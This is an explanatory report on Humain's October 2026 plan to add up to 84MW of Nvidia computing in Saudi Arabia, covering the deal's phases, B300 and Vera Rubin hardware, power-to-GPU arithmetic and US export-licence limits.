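# Humain's 84MW expansion of its Nvidia deal (October 2026)

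## Humain, Nvidia and what was announced

On 22 October 2026, news outlets reported that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed artificial intelligence company, would expand its partnership with the American chip company Nvidia by up to 84 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity. Humain estimates that this will amount to about 27,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for training and running AI models. It plans to start installing them in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027. The expansion has two phases, and final agreements for the second, much larger one were still pending when the news came out.

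Nearly everything known about the terms comes from two articles. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, published *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) first, after its reporters had spoken to Humain's chief executive. Eight hours later, EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported the newspaper's details alongside Humain's public post, which was much less specific.

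### The two companies

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. The oil company Aramco completed its purchase of a 49% stake shortly after the 84MW plan became public, leaving PIF with the majority, according to MEED's *Aramco acquires stake in PIF-backed Humain* (2026). Tareq Amin, who runs Humain, was previously chief executive of the mobile operator Rakuten Mobile, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

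Humain's press releases describe a business that spans infrastructure and cloud platforms, Arabic large language models (systems trained on text that can write and answer questions) and AI products for particular industries. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) traces the company's path from its first Arabic model, Allam, through Humain Chat, a line of computers named Horizon and a product called Humain One, to preparations for a stock market listing with no fixed date or size. Humain commissioned humain-m3, the Arabic model it presented in September 2026, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*.

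Humain Cloud, which rents computing in Saudi Arabia to companies and government bodies, is the part of the company that matters most for the 84MW plan. Humain launched it on Nvidia hardware at the start of September 2026, seven weeks before the plan became public.

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs) and the servers, racks and networking equipment that go around them. GPUs were first used to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Neural networks, the mathematical structures behind current AI models, need the same kind of calculation in far larger amounts, both in training (when the model learns from data) and in inference (when the finished model answers requests). This has increased demand for GPUs. Kelly (2026) reported in *'Now, compute is revenue'* that Nvidia's data centre revenue had risen 117% in a year.

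Much of this equipment reaches buyers through server makers such as HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. Buyers then have to house, power and cool the machines and find people to use them. An "Nvidia deal" therefore covers only the equipment, which is one expensive part of a working data centre.

Two Nvidia products figure in the plan:

- The HGX B300 is a server platform with eight GPUs of the generation that Nvidia calls Blackwell Ultra. Buyers order it in bulk. Converge Digest describes a purchase by the cloud company QumulusAI of 1,632 such GPUs in 204 systems.
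- Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia sells it mainly as the NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that works as one large machine. The version offered by HPE (2026) holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed the GPUs with work, and HPE aims it at models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Nvidia says Vera Rubin, the product Humain would be buying, is in production, with racks already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other companies.

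Humain also works with other chipmakers. It struck a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's chief rival, for 500MW of computing within five years, and signed a partnership with Qualcomm, Fortune (2025) reported. By September 2026, Humain was using AMD equipment to serve customers in Saudi Arabia, according to TelecomTV.

### Why the capacity is in megawatts

A megawatt is one million watts of electrical power, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The data centre industry states the size of its projects by power rather than by number of chips or computing speed.

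The habit is practical because a building's grid connection, transformers and cooling plant all have a maximum load and take a long time to build. An operator that has secured 50MW can install one generation of GPUs and replace it with another some years later, within the same 50MW. Companies now also compete for power. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) names access to power, along with customer commitments and financing, as a driving force behind new data centre agreements. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) argues that the country has plenty of chip announcements but too few power connections that arrive on time.

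Megawatts measure a data centre's power, not its computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, compares sites by converting their chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. *AI data centers updates*, its running log, puts a Huawei site at Wuhu in China at 199MW and about 97,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic's Lake Mariner site at 210MW and about 293,000. Lake Mariner therefore has about three times the computing capacity with nearly the same power.

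Humain's whole 84MW plan would have about a tenth of the power capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site, which Epoch AI lists at 824MW with about 302,400 B300 chips. That makes it a moderate project by the standards of late 2026.

A figure in megawatts can also be misread because it may refer to either the IT load, which is the power drawn by the computing equipment alone, or the facility's total power, which includes cooling and electrical losses. Total power divided by IT load is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). At a PUE of 1.4, a facility needs 40% more power than its computers use.

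For Humain's figure, this distinction makes a difference of tens of megawatts. If 84MW is the IT load, a facility with a PUE of 1.4 needs about 118MW from the grid (84 × 1.4). If 84MW is the total, only 60MW reaches the computers (84 ÷ 1.4). EconoTimes describes the figure as "AI computing capacity", which fits the first reading better but doesn't settle the question. Nexithon Technologies also gives the capacity of the GPUs financed by a loan Humain signed in November as IT load. Humain may well use the same convention for the 84MW plan, but it has not defined "capacity" there.

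### The terms of the plan

The table separates what Humain announced in its own post from what The National reported. The GPU numbers for the two parts of phase two are calculated by dividing the reported total of about 21,000 in proportion to each part's megawatts.

| Part of the plan | Capacity | GPUs | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | Up to 84MW | About 27,000 | From the fourth quarter of 2026 into 2027 | Humain announced it |
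| Phase one: HGX B300 | 14MW | About 6,000 | Start in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Humain announced the chip generation and the quarter; The National reported the size, model and GPU count |
| Phase two: Vera Rubin for an unnamed US customer | 50MW | About 15,000 (calculated) | Target June 2027 | Humain announced Vera Rubin for 2027; The National reported the rest; final agreement outstanding |
| Phase two: Vera Rubin for Humain Cloud | 20MW | About 6,000 (calculated) | Target July or August 2027 | Humain announced Vera Rubin for 2027; The National reported the rest; final agreement outstanding |

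The phases in The National's report add up exactly to Humain's totals of 84MW (14 + 70) and 27,000 GPUs (6,000 + 21,000). Humain left this breakdown out of its post, but it probably came from the company, since Amin spoke to the newspaper. EconoTimes attributes none of the plan's figures to Nvidia, so the public terms are Humain's account of the deal.

Phase one accounts for a sixth of the planned power and a little over a fifth of the GPUs. It is also the only part that EconoTimes does not describe as conditional on final agreements. The remaining 70MW depends on agreements and deployment plans that were not final in October. The US customer accounts for 50MW, or about 60% of the total. If that customer withdrew and was not replaced, the plan would shrink to 34MW.

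The phrase "up to" sets a maximum, and Humain has given no minimum, so an installation of 40MW would still be consistent with what the company announced.

EconoTimes calls June 2027 the project's "target" but adds that Humain's announcement gave no precise dates for commissioning (the testing and handover of a facility before normal use). June could be when the racks arrive, when engineers switch them on or when the customer starts paying, and these can be far apart. Phase one has a starting quarter but no completion date.

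### What remains undisclosed

The largest gap in Humain's announcement is financial. It gave no contract value or financing terms, as EconoTimes points out, and it named no customers. It is also unclear whether the "partnership" is a firm purchase order, a reservation of future supply or a statement of intent.

The location is also uncertain, as EconoTimes names no site for either phase. Amin told The National that the aim was to "bring the next generations of Nvidia-accelerated computing into Saudi Arabia", so all 84MW would probably be in the kingdom, including the part for the American customer. This is worth checking once Humain names its sites, because its November 2025 agreement with Nvidia also covered projects in the United States.

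It is also unclear what form the phase-two hardware will take, because the reports mention only Vera Rubin, the name of a generation. Its main product is the NVL72 rack, but HPE also sells a server built on an eight-GPU version, the HGX Rubin NVL8. The choice affects how the building must deliver power and cooling.

Humain did not make clear in its post whether the 84MW expansion counts toward its earlier targets with Nvidia or adds to them, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia announced a target of up to 500MW over five years in May 2025, and Humain announced one of up to 600,000 GPUs over three years in November 2025 (HUMAIN, 2025). If the expansion counts toward these targets, it would supply about 17% of the megawatts and 4.5% of the GPUs.

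A smaller, more recent target gives a better clue. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reported on 1 September that Humain Cloud was operating 1.1MW of HGX B300 systems and would grow to 35.1MW by 2027. That target equals the 1.1MW already running plus the 14MW of phase one and the 20MW that phase two reserves for Humain Cloud.

Neither Ismail nor EconoTimes draws this connection, and a matching sum does not prove it. But the sum matches to the decimal place, phase one uses the same hardware model that the cloud already uses, and the dates are close. Middle East AI News gave mid-2027 for the cloud's expansion to roughly 35MW, and the last 20MW of the plan is due in July or August. Most likely, 34MW of the 84MW had been public since the beginning of September, and only the 50MW for the US customer was new in October. If so, phase one is for Humain Cloud,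 which the October reports leave open.

Humain's November announcements do not seem to have revised any of these terms. On 8 November it signed two loan agreements, worth up to $667 million in total, with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). One of the loans pays for GPUs with an IT load of roughly 25MW. That figure does not match any of the plan's blocks of 14, 50 and 20MW, and Nexithon Technologies does not link the loan to the plan when describing the two facilities. Four days later, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reported on the company's next products. The first date in the 84MW plan that can be checked is 31 December 2026, the deadline Humain set for starting phase one.

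## The chips, and how 84 megawatts becomes 27,000 GPUs

Humain's figures work out to about 2.3kW per GPU in phase one and 3.3kW in phase two, both somewhat above the hardware's rated power. The margin is enough for networking and storage but not for much cooling, so the 84MW is more likely to be IT load than the facility's total power. Phase two would provide about 90% of the plan's computing speed, measured in the 4-bit arithmetic that AI models increasingly use.

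### The HGX B300 server

Phase one uses the HGX B300, an eight-GPU board that server makers build into their own machines. The eight GPUs have 2.1TB of memory in total, and a language model has to be held in this memory while it runs. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in four bits, takes up about 0.5TB, so one server can hold it and still have space for the text it is working on.

The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of the result and passes it to the others, so slow links delay them all. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a specification page from a chip research firm, lists the NVLink speed as 900GB per second for each GPU. The network between servers carries 800 gigabits, or 100GB, per second. A job that needs more than the eight GPUs in one server therefore sends some of its data at one-ninth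 the speed.

The DGX B300, Nvidia's own server with the same eight GPUs, has a system power of 14.5kW or 15.1kW, depending on how the rack supplies electricity, according to AMAX's *NVIDIA DGX B300 datasheet* (2025). Nvidia says the server fits traditional enterprise racks, and four of them in one rack would draw about 60kW. If a hall cannot deliver that much to a single rack, its operator can install one or two servers per rack and use more floor space. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) covers both air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions. These options make the HGX B300 suitable for existing halls.

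### The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

Phase two probably uses the NVL72, a rack in which NVLink connects all 72 GPUs so that software can use their 20.7TB of memory as a single pool. Lockwood, who publishes notes on data centre hardware, counts 5,000 copper cables in each rack, with a total length of two miles. The connections are short, so an operator cannot spread these GPUs across a hall as it can with separate servers.

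All the power therefore has to arrive in one place. Nvidia gives the rack a thermal design power of 227kW at its highest setting, as much as fifteen B300 servers. Engineers use this figure to plan wiring and cooling, and actual consumption is often lower. Nvidia also offers a setting that gives the most work per watt, which lowers the rack's power to 187kW, according to manishklach, a personal technical site. The same site puts the previous generation's rack at about 142kW.

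Fans cannot remove this much heat, so every component in the new rack is liquid-cooled. Nvidia designed the rack for liquid that enters at 45°C, which is warm enough that outside air can do much of the cooling in many climates, though this is harder in Saudi summers. The building needs pipes, heat exchangers and heavy electrical feeds at each rack position before the first rack arrives, and few older data halls have them.

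The table compares the two machines. Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, so Nvidia quotes a separate speed for each size. A petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a million billion operations per second. "Dense" speeds count only operations the chip carries out, while "sparse" speeds also count operations it can skip because some of the numbers are zero. The 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for the HGX B300 are SemiAnalysis' single-chip figures multiplied by eight.

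| | HGX B300 server | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 72 |
| GPU memory | 2.1TB | 20.7TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 64TB per second | 1,400TB per second |
| Total NVLink bandwidth | 14.4TB per second | 216TB per second |
| 4-bit speed, dense | 108 PFLOPS | 2,520 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit speed, dense | 36 PFLOPS | 1,260 PFLOPS |
| 16-bit speed, dense | 18 PFLOPS | 288 PFLOPS |
| Rated power | 14.5–15.1kW | Up to 227kW |
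| Cooling | Air or liquid | Liquid |

Nvidia changed some of the Rubin specifications during 2026, so figures in older articles can be out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists a memory bandwidth of 22TB per second for each GPU, while Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2TB. Memory bandwidth matters because a GPU has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates text. The rack's NVLink bandwidth was 260TB per second in an earlier Nvidia datasheet and is now 216TB. Power per GPU rose from 1.8kW to 2.3kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*.

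### What counts as one GPU

A Rubin GPU is a package containing two large pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia at first counted dies when naming the rack, which it called the Vera Rubin NVL144. It later went back to counting packages and renamed the rack the NVL72, which an editor's note from Nvidia describes as a branding change. The hardware stayed the same size. Lockwood's notes list the NVL144 at 3.6 exaFLOPS (3,600 PFLOPS) of 4-bit inference speed, the same figure Nvidia now lists for the NVL72.

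Humain has not said whether it counts GPUs as packages or dies, but given the power figures, both of its numbers only make sense as packages. If its 21,000 Rubin GPUs were dies, phase two would consist of about 146 racks with 480kW each, more than twice the rated maximum. The Blackwell Ultra GPU also has two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, and counting dies there would leave 375 servers with 37kW each.

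### From megawatts to GPUs

The arithmetic for phase one is:

- 14,000kW ÷ 6,000 GPUs = 2.3kW per GPU
- 6,000 GPUs ÷ 8 per server = 750 servers
- 14,000kW ÷ 750 servers = 18.7kW per server

For phase two, assuming NVL72 racks, it is:

- 70,000kW ÷ 21,000 GPUs = 3.3kW per GPU
- 21,000 GPUs ÷ 72 per rack = about 292 racks
- 70,000kW ÷ 292 racks = about 240kW per rack

Humain's allowance is therefore 24% above the rated power of a B300 server (at 15.1kW) and 6% above the maximum for a Vera Rubin rack. Network switches, storage and the ordinary servers that manage a cluster have to fit within these margins.

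The 6% is a thin margin. If Humain set aside a tenth of phase two's power for this other equipment and ran every rack at 227kW, it would have room for about 277 racks, or 20,000 GPUs. The reported figures give exactly 300 GPUs per megawatt, and 21,000 does not divide evenly into racks of 72. Humain probably estimated the number of GPUs by multiplying its megawatts by a planning ratio, in which case the number could still change by a thousand or more once it has a detailed design.

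If Humain chose the HGX Rubin NVL8 instead, phase two would have 2,625 servers rather than 292 racks. Both platforms use the same GPU, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, so the estimates of computing speed below would change little.

### IT load or total power

Rated power offers a way to test which of the two Humain means by 84MW.

The 750 servers in phase one need 11.3MW at their rated 15.1kW each. If the 14MW is IT load, that leaves a comfortable 2.7MW for networking and storage. If it is the whole facility's power, Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems, which would leave 11.2MW for computers, slightly less than the servers alone need.

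Phase two is less clear-cut because its 70MW could refer to the IT load or to the whole facility. Its 292 racks need 66.3MW at the highest setting, which would fit within 70MW of IT load. But at the PUE of 1.1 that Nvidia expects for Vera Rubin, a 70MW facility would have 63.6MW for computers. That is enough only for the efficient setting, at which the racks need 54.6MW.

The next table shows the largest number of GPUs that would fit under each reading if networking and storage used no power at all.

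| Meaning of 84MW | Power for computers | Blackwell Ultra GPUs | Rubin GPUs at 227kW per rack | Rubin GPUs at 187kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 84MW | 7,400 | 22,200 | 27,000 |
| Total power, PUE of 1.2 | 70MW | 6,200 | 18,500 | 22,500 |
| Total power, PUE of 1.4 | 60MW | 5,300 | 15,900 | 19,300 |
| Humain's own figures | – | 6,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |

Both of Humain's numbers fit with the hardware at full rated power only if the 84MW is IT load. If it is total power, they fit at a PUE of 1.2 if the Rubin racks stay at 187kW and phase one's networking uses almost nothing. At 1.4, neither number fits. A simpler calculation uses Humain's own power per GPU, including its allowance for networking. This gives 27,000 GPUs if 84MW is IT load, 22,500 if it is total power at a PUE of 1.2, and about 19,300 at 1.4.

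Other Vera Rubin projects also have more power per GPU. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* puts 1,152 GPUs in a 5MW power envelope, or 4.3kW per GPU. Nvidia (2026) is working with Noetra on a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 140MW of data centre capacity, or 5.1kW per GPU. Humain's 3.3kW would be very low if it included cooling. If it covered only IT load, it would match Supermicro's figure at a PUE of 1.3. Neither company defines its megawatts exactly, so this is weaker evidence than the rated power.

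Power management is the main reason for doubt. Racks rarely all need maximum power at once, and Nvidia sells a package of software and design methods, MaxLPS, that moves unused power from one rack to another. In an illustrative case from Nvidia, 1MW supports 400 Rubin GPUs at a PUE of 1.1. At that ratio, phase two's 21,000 GPUs would need only 52.5MW in total. But the case assumes the GPUs run inference, Nvidia is still testing the method on Vera Rubin, and Humain has not announced that it will use MaxLPS.

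The 84MW figure is probably IT load, since both of Humain's November loans use that convention. The second loan, for grid connections, covers up to 1GW of future IT capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies. If so, at a PUE of 1.2, the facilities would need about 101MW of electricity.

### Total computing speed

Multiplying each GPU's peak speed by the number of GPUs gives the totals below, in exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations per second).

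| Number format | Phase one | Phase two | Total | Phase two's speed per megawatt relative to phase one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 13.5 | 84 | 97.5 | 1.2 times |
| 8-bit, dense | 27 | 368 | 395 | 2.7 times |
| 4-bit, dense | 81 | 735 | 816 | 1.8 times |
| 4-bit, sparse | 108 | 1,050 | 1,158 | 1.9 times |

Humain could truthfully describe the same machines as having 98 or 1,158 exaFLOPS, so a speed without a number format means little. Developers often train models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats and run finished models in 8-bit or 4-bit. The 4-bit dense figure of 816 exaFLOPS is a reasonable headline for a plan mostly for inference, but a customer training models in 16-bit would get less than an eighth of that speed.

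GPU counts are misleading for a similar reason. Phase one has more than a fifth of the GPUs but only 10% of the total 4-bit dense speed. The unnamed US customer's 15,000 Rubin GPUs would account for 64% of that speed, so losing that customer would hurt the plan slightly more than the customer's share of the megawatts suggests.

The difference between generations also changes how the plan compares with other sites. OpenAI's Abilene site uses B300s. If each of those chips runs as fast as one in an HGX server, Humain's machines would have about a fifth of Abilene's 4-bit speed with about a tenth of the power.

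Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful output, which also depends on memory, links and software. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that the cloud company CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on a live Vera Rubin rack and measured ten times more tokens per second per megawatt than on the previous generation's rack. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. That gain is far larger than any ratio in the table, but it applies to one model and one type of work. CoreWeave also compared two 72-GPU racks, so Humain should not expect the same ratio between its B300 servers and its Rubin racks.

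### Electricity use

Drawing 84MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 736 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the 84MW covers only the IT equipment, cooling and electrical losses raise the total to 883GWh at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 and 1,030GWh at 1.4.

Actual use would be lower. In one example from Nvidia, racks allocated a total of 540kW leave 170kW unused, an average load of about 69%. At 70%, the computers in the 84MW plan would use 515GWh a year, and the whole facilities 618GWh at a PUE of 1.2 or 721GWh at 1.4. Training tends to keep GPUs closer to their maximum than inference does, so electricity use will depend heavily on the US customer's type of work.

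Humain said at the launch that utilisation of its existing B300 cluster already exceeded 90%, Middle East AI News reported. This figure is only a limited guide to power draw. Cloud companies often use "utilisation" to mean the share of GPUs that customers have reserved or kept busy, and a busy GPU can draw much less than its rated power while it waits for data.

Consumption in 2027 would also be well below a full year's figure because most of the machines arrive around the middle of the year. If phase one runs from January, the US customer's 50MW from 1 July and Humain Cloud's 20MW from 1 September, the IT equipment would use only about 400GWh that year, even at full load.

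### Whether Vera Rubin can arrive by mid-2027

Nvidia presented the NVL72 version of Vera Rubin at the CES trade show in January 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. It kept to that schedule, and by late July production was increasing across more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries and the first cloud companies had racks running. In August, *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the NVL72 was in full production, along with a companion system for generating text faster.

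Nvidia's November results showed that deliveries of Vera Rubin had become substantial. It brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is almost a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the product was "off to an explosive start" and that the company's roadmap was on track.

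Supply should grow further before Humain needs its racks. Nvidia expects revenue to rise by about 75% in its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Some of the increase may come from higher prices, since Shilov also reports that Nvidia revised its pricing because of rising costs. But growth this large would be hard to reach without shipping many more machines.

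Humain will be competing with much larger buyers for Rubin GPUs. Mujtaba reports in *130,000 Rubin GPUs Are Being Deployed at Nscale For Microsoft* that Nscale, a data centre company that supplies Microsoft, is adding 30,000 Rubin GPUs to the 100,000 it already planned to deploy in 2027. Humain's 21,000 are about a sixth of Nscale's 130,000. The smaller order is easier to fill, but it gives Humain less influence with Nvidia if supply runs short.

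Installation in mid-2027 is plausible as far as manufacturing is concerned. The first cloud companies to receive these racks will have run them for almost a year by then, giving Nvidia and the server makers time to fix early faults. Production problems are even less likely to affect phase one, because Nvidia already ships B300 systems and Humain already operates some. For phase two, Humain needs a confirmed place in Nvidia's delivery schedule. It had not announced one in October, when the final agreements were still open.

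## US permission to export the chips

Nvidia and its server partners need an export licence from the US Commerce Department to ship GPUs to Saudi Arabia, even if the user is an American company. In November 2025 the department approved exports to Humain of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That limit should cover the 34MW of the 84MW plan that is not meant for the US customer, but probably not the customer's 50MW as well, so most of phase two may depend on further permission.

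### How the licence requirement works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. The regulations apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan, but the regulations also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A server maker in Taiwan therefore needs the same permission as one in California.

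Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination and on where the recipient has its headquarters. BIS sorts countries into groups. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule published in July 2026, describes the licence requirement for AI chips as covering Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to a favoured group. Humain's chips need a licence because Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the group for missile technology concerns.

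Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for the chips wherever it takes delivery (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh would therefore face a separate restriction from the one that applies to Humain.

The exporter applies for the licence, not the buyer. For the 84MW plan, that means Nvidia or whichever company builds the servers. The application names the ultimate consignee, who receives the equipment, and the end users, who may be different. For example, Humain could be the consignee for racks that the US customer uses. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and can attach conditions to a licence.

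BIS has set out what it examines in several related programmes:

- In 2024 it created a way to approve data centre operators in advance. Operators might have to give details of their customers, security measures and compliance procedures, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.
- For companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it considers US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its track record.
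- For certain chips going to China and Macau, the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include customer checks, testing and lists of remote users.

None of these sets out the conditions that apply to Humain, but they suggest that BIS cares as much about who uses a data centre as about who owns it.

### The November 2025 approval

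On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports to Humain and to G42, an AI company in the UAE. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The GB300 combines Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the generation also used in phase one, with Nvidia's general-purpose processors.

The approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not describe them, but said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance. Some details may therefore still have been open, and Humain would have had to settle them before it could use the approval in full.

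The department also promised to keep supporting exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia, so it did not present 35,000 as a permanent limit. Later approvals are hard to trace because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Humain's suppliers could have obtained further licences without a public announcement, so the limit may now be higher than the department announced in 2025.

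Humain already runs Nvidia B300s and, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), AMD's MI355X GPUs, so the US has clearly permitted some exports. Export controls therefore limit how much Humain can install and on what terms, but do not block exports entirely.

### Whether the plan fits under the ceiling

The plan's 27,000 GPUs are 8,000 below the ceiling if the limit counts chips, but they may exceed it if the limit measures computing power, because a Rubin GPU is much faster than a GB300. The department approved an "equivalent". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described the limit as computing power equal to 35,000 GB300 processors, while Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) omitted the word and described it as up to 35,000 chips. Bloomberg's reading is closer to the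 department's wording and makes more sense as policy, since a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with every new generation.

The result then depends on how the department measures computing power. In a GB300 rack, each GPU reaches about 15 PFLOPS in dense 4-bit arithmetic, 5 in 8-bit and 2.5 in 16-bit, slightly more than GPUs of the same generation reach in an HGX server. A Rubin GPU reaches 35, 17.5 and 4 at the same precisions. The table uses these figures to convert each part of the plan into GB300s, counting a GB300 as one GPU.

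| Way of counting | Phase one | Rubin GPUs for Humain Cloud | Rubin GPUs for the US customer | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 6,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |
| 16-bit speed | 5,400 | 9,600 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| 4-bit speed | 5,400 | 14,000 | 35,000 | 54,400 |
| 8-bit speed | 5,400 | 21,000 | 52,500 | 78,900 |

The whole plan exceeds 35,000 on every measure of speed. Without the US customer, the total falls to between 15,000 and 26,400, depending on the measure.

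The 4-bit row is probably the best guide because it gives the same result as the government's measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using the format that gives the highest result. A GB300 GPU scores 60,000 (15,000 × 4) and a Rubin GPU scores 140,000 (35,000 × 4).

Humain's approval covers 2.1 billion TPP (35,000 × 60,000), and the plan needs about 3.3 billion. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 but never enforced, would have set a quota of 790 million TPP for a whole country. A country could have doubled that to 1.58 billion by giving Washington certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Humain's approval alone exceeds even the doubled quota.

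Humain's existing equipment also uses up part of the ceiling. If the 1.1MW of B300 systems at Humain Cloud use as much power per GPU as phase one, they contain about 470 GPUs, or some 400 GB300 equivalents. AMD's systems, which also need licences, are the larger unknown, because it is not public how many there are or whether they count toward the 35,000. On the TPP measure, the existing Nvidia systems and the 34MW total 19,800 GB300 equivalents, leaving about 15,200 for AMD equipment.

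If the US customer's GPUs count against the same allowance, Humain would have room for about 12,500 Rubin GPUs after phase one, before counting any AMD chips. That would be enough for about 42MW of phase two's 70MW.

This result would change if the department was counting modules, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. The ceiling would then be about 70,000 GPUs, and the plan would fit under it as measured by TPP (54,400) but not by 8-bit speed (78,900). The department's phrase "Blackwell chips" makes this reading less likely, but the public statement does not rule it out.

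### The UAE's easier terms

In July 2026, the UAE gained much better access than Saudi Arabia has when BIS moved it from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of close US allies. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that Saudi Arabia is not in A:5 and that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods.

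A recipient in the UAE needs BIS's approval by name unless it is a UAE government agency, according to *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The guide corrects press reports that described the hardware as simply licence-free. The ultimate consignee and every end user must qualify, so an approved customer would not be enough if the data centre's operator were unapproved.

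The approved companies are G42 and its affiliate Core42, along with eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies by then or BIS renews it. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

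Similar terms would let Humain's suppliers ship Rubin GPUs without a new licence each time. But Humain would not qualify automatically, even if the US extended the UAE's rules to Saudi Arabia unchanged. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, so Humain would need approval by name, like G42.

The UAE also offered the United States things that Saudi Arabia would need time to match. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its role in the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of direct investment in the American economy. BIS added in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the country had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI projects with investments in American ones.

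### The November 2026 rule

Combs (2026) reported a further change in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, published by The National on 16 November. Despite the word "finalises" in the headline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still revise the rule. It is an "interim final rule", which took effect on 19 November and is open to public comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

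The rule changes little for shipments to Saudi Arabia, which needed licences before November and still need them. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement, but keeps the requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high.

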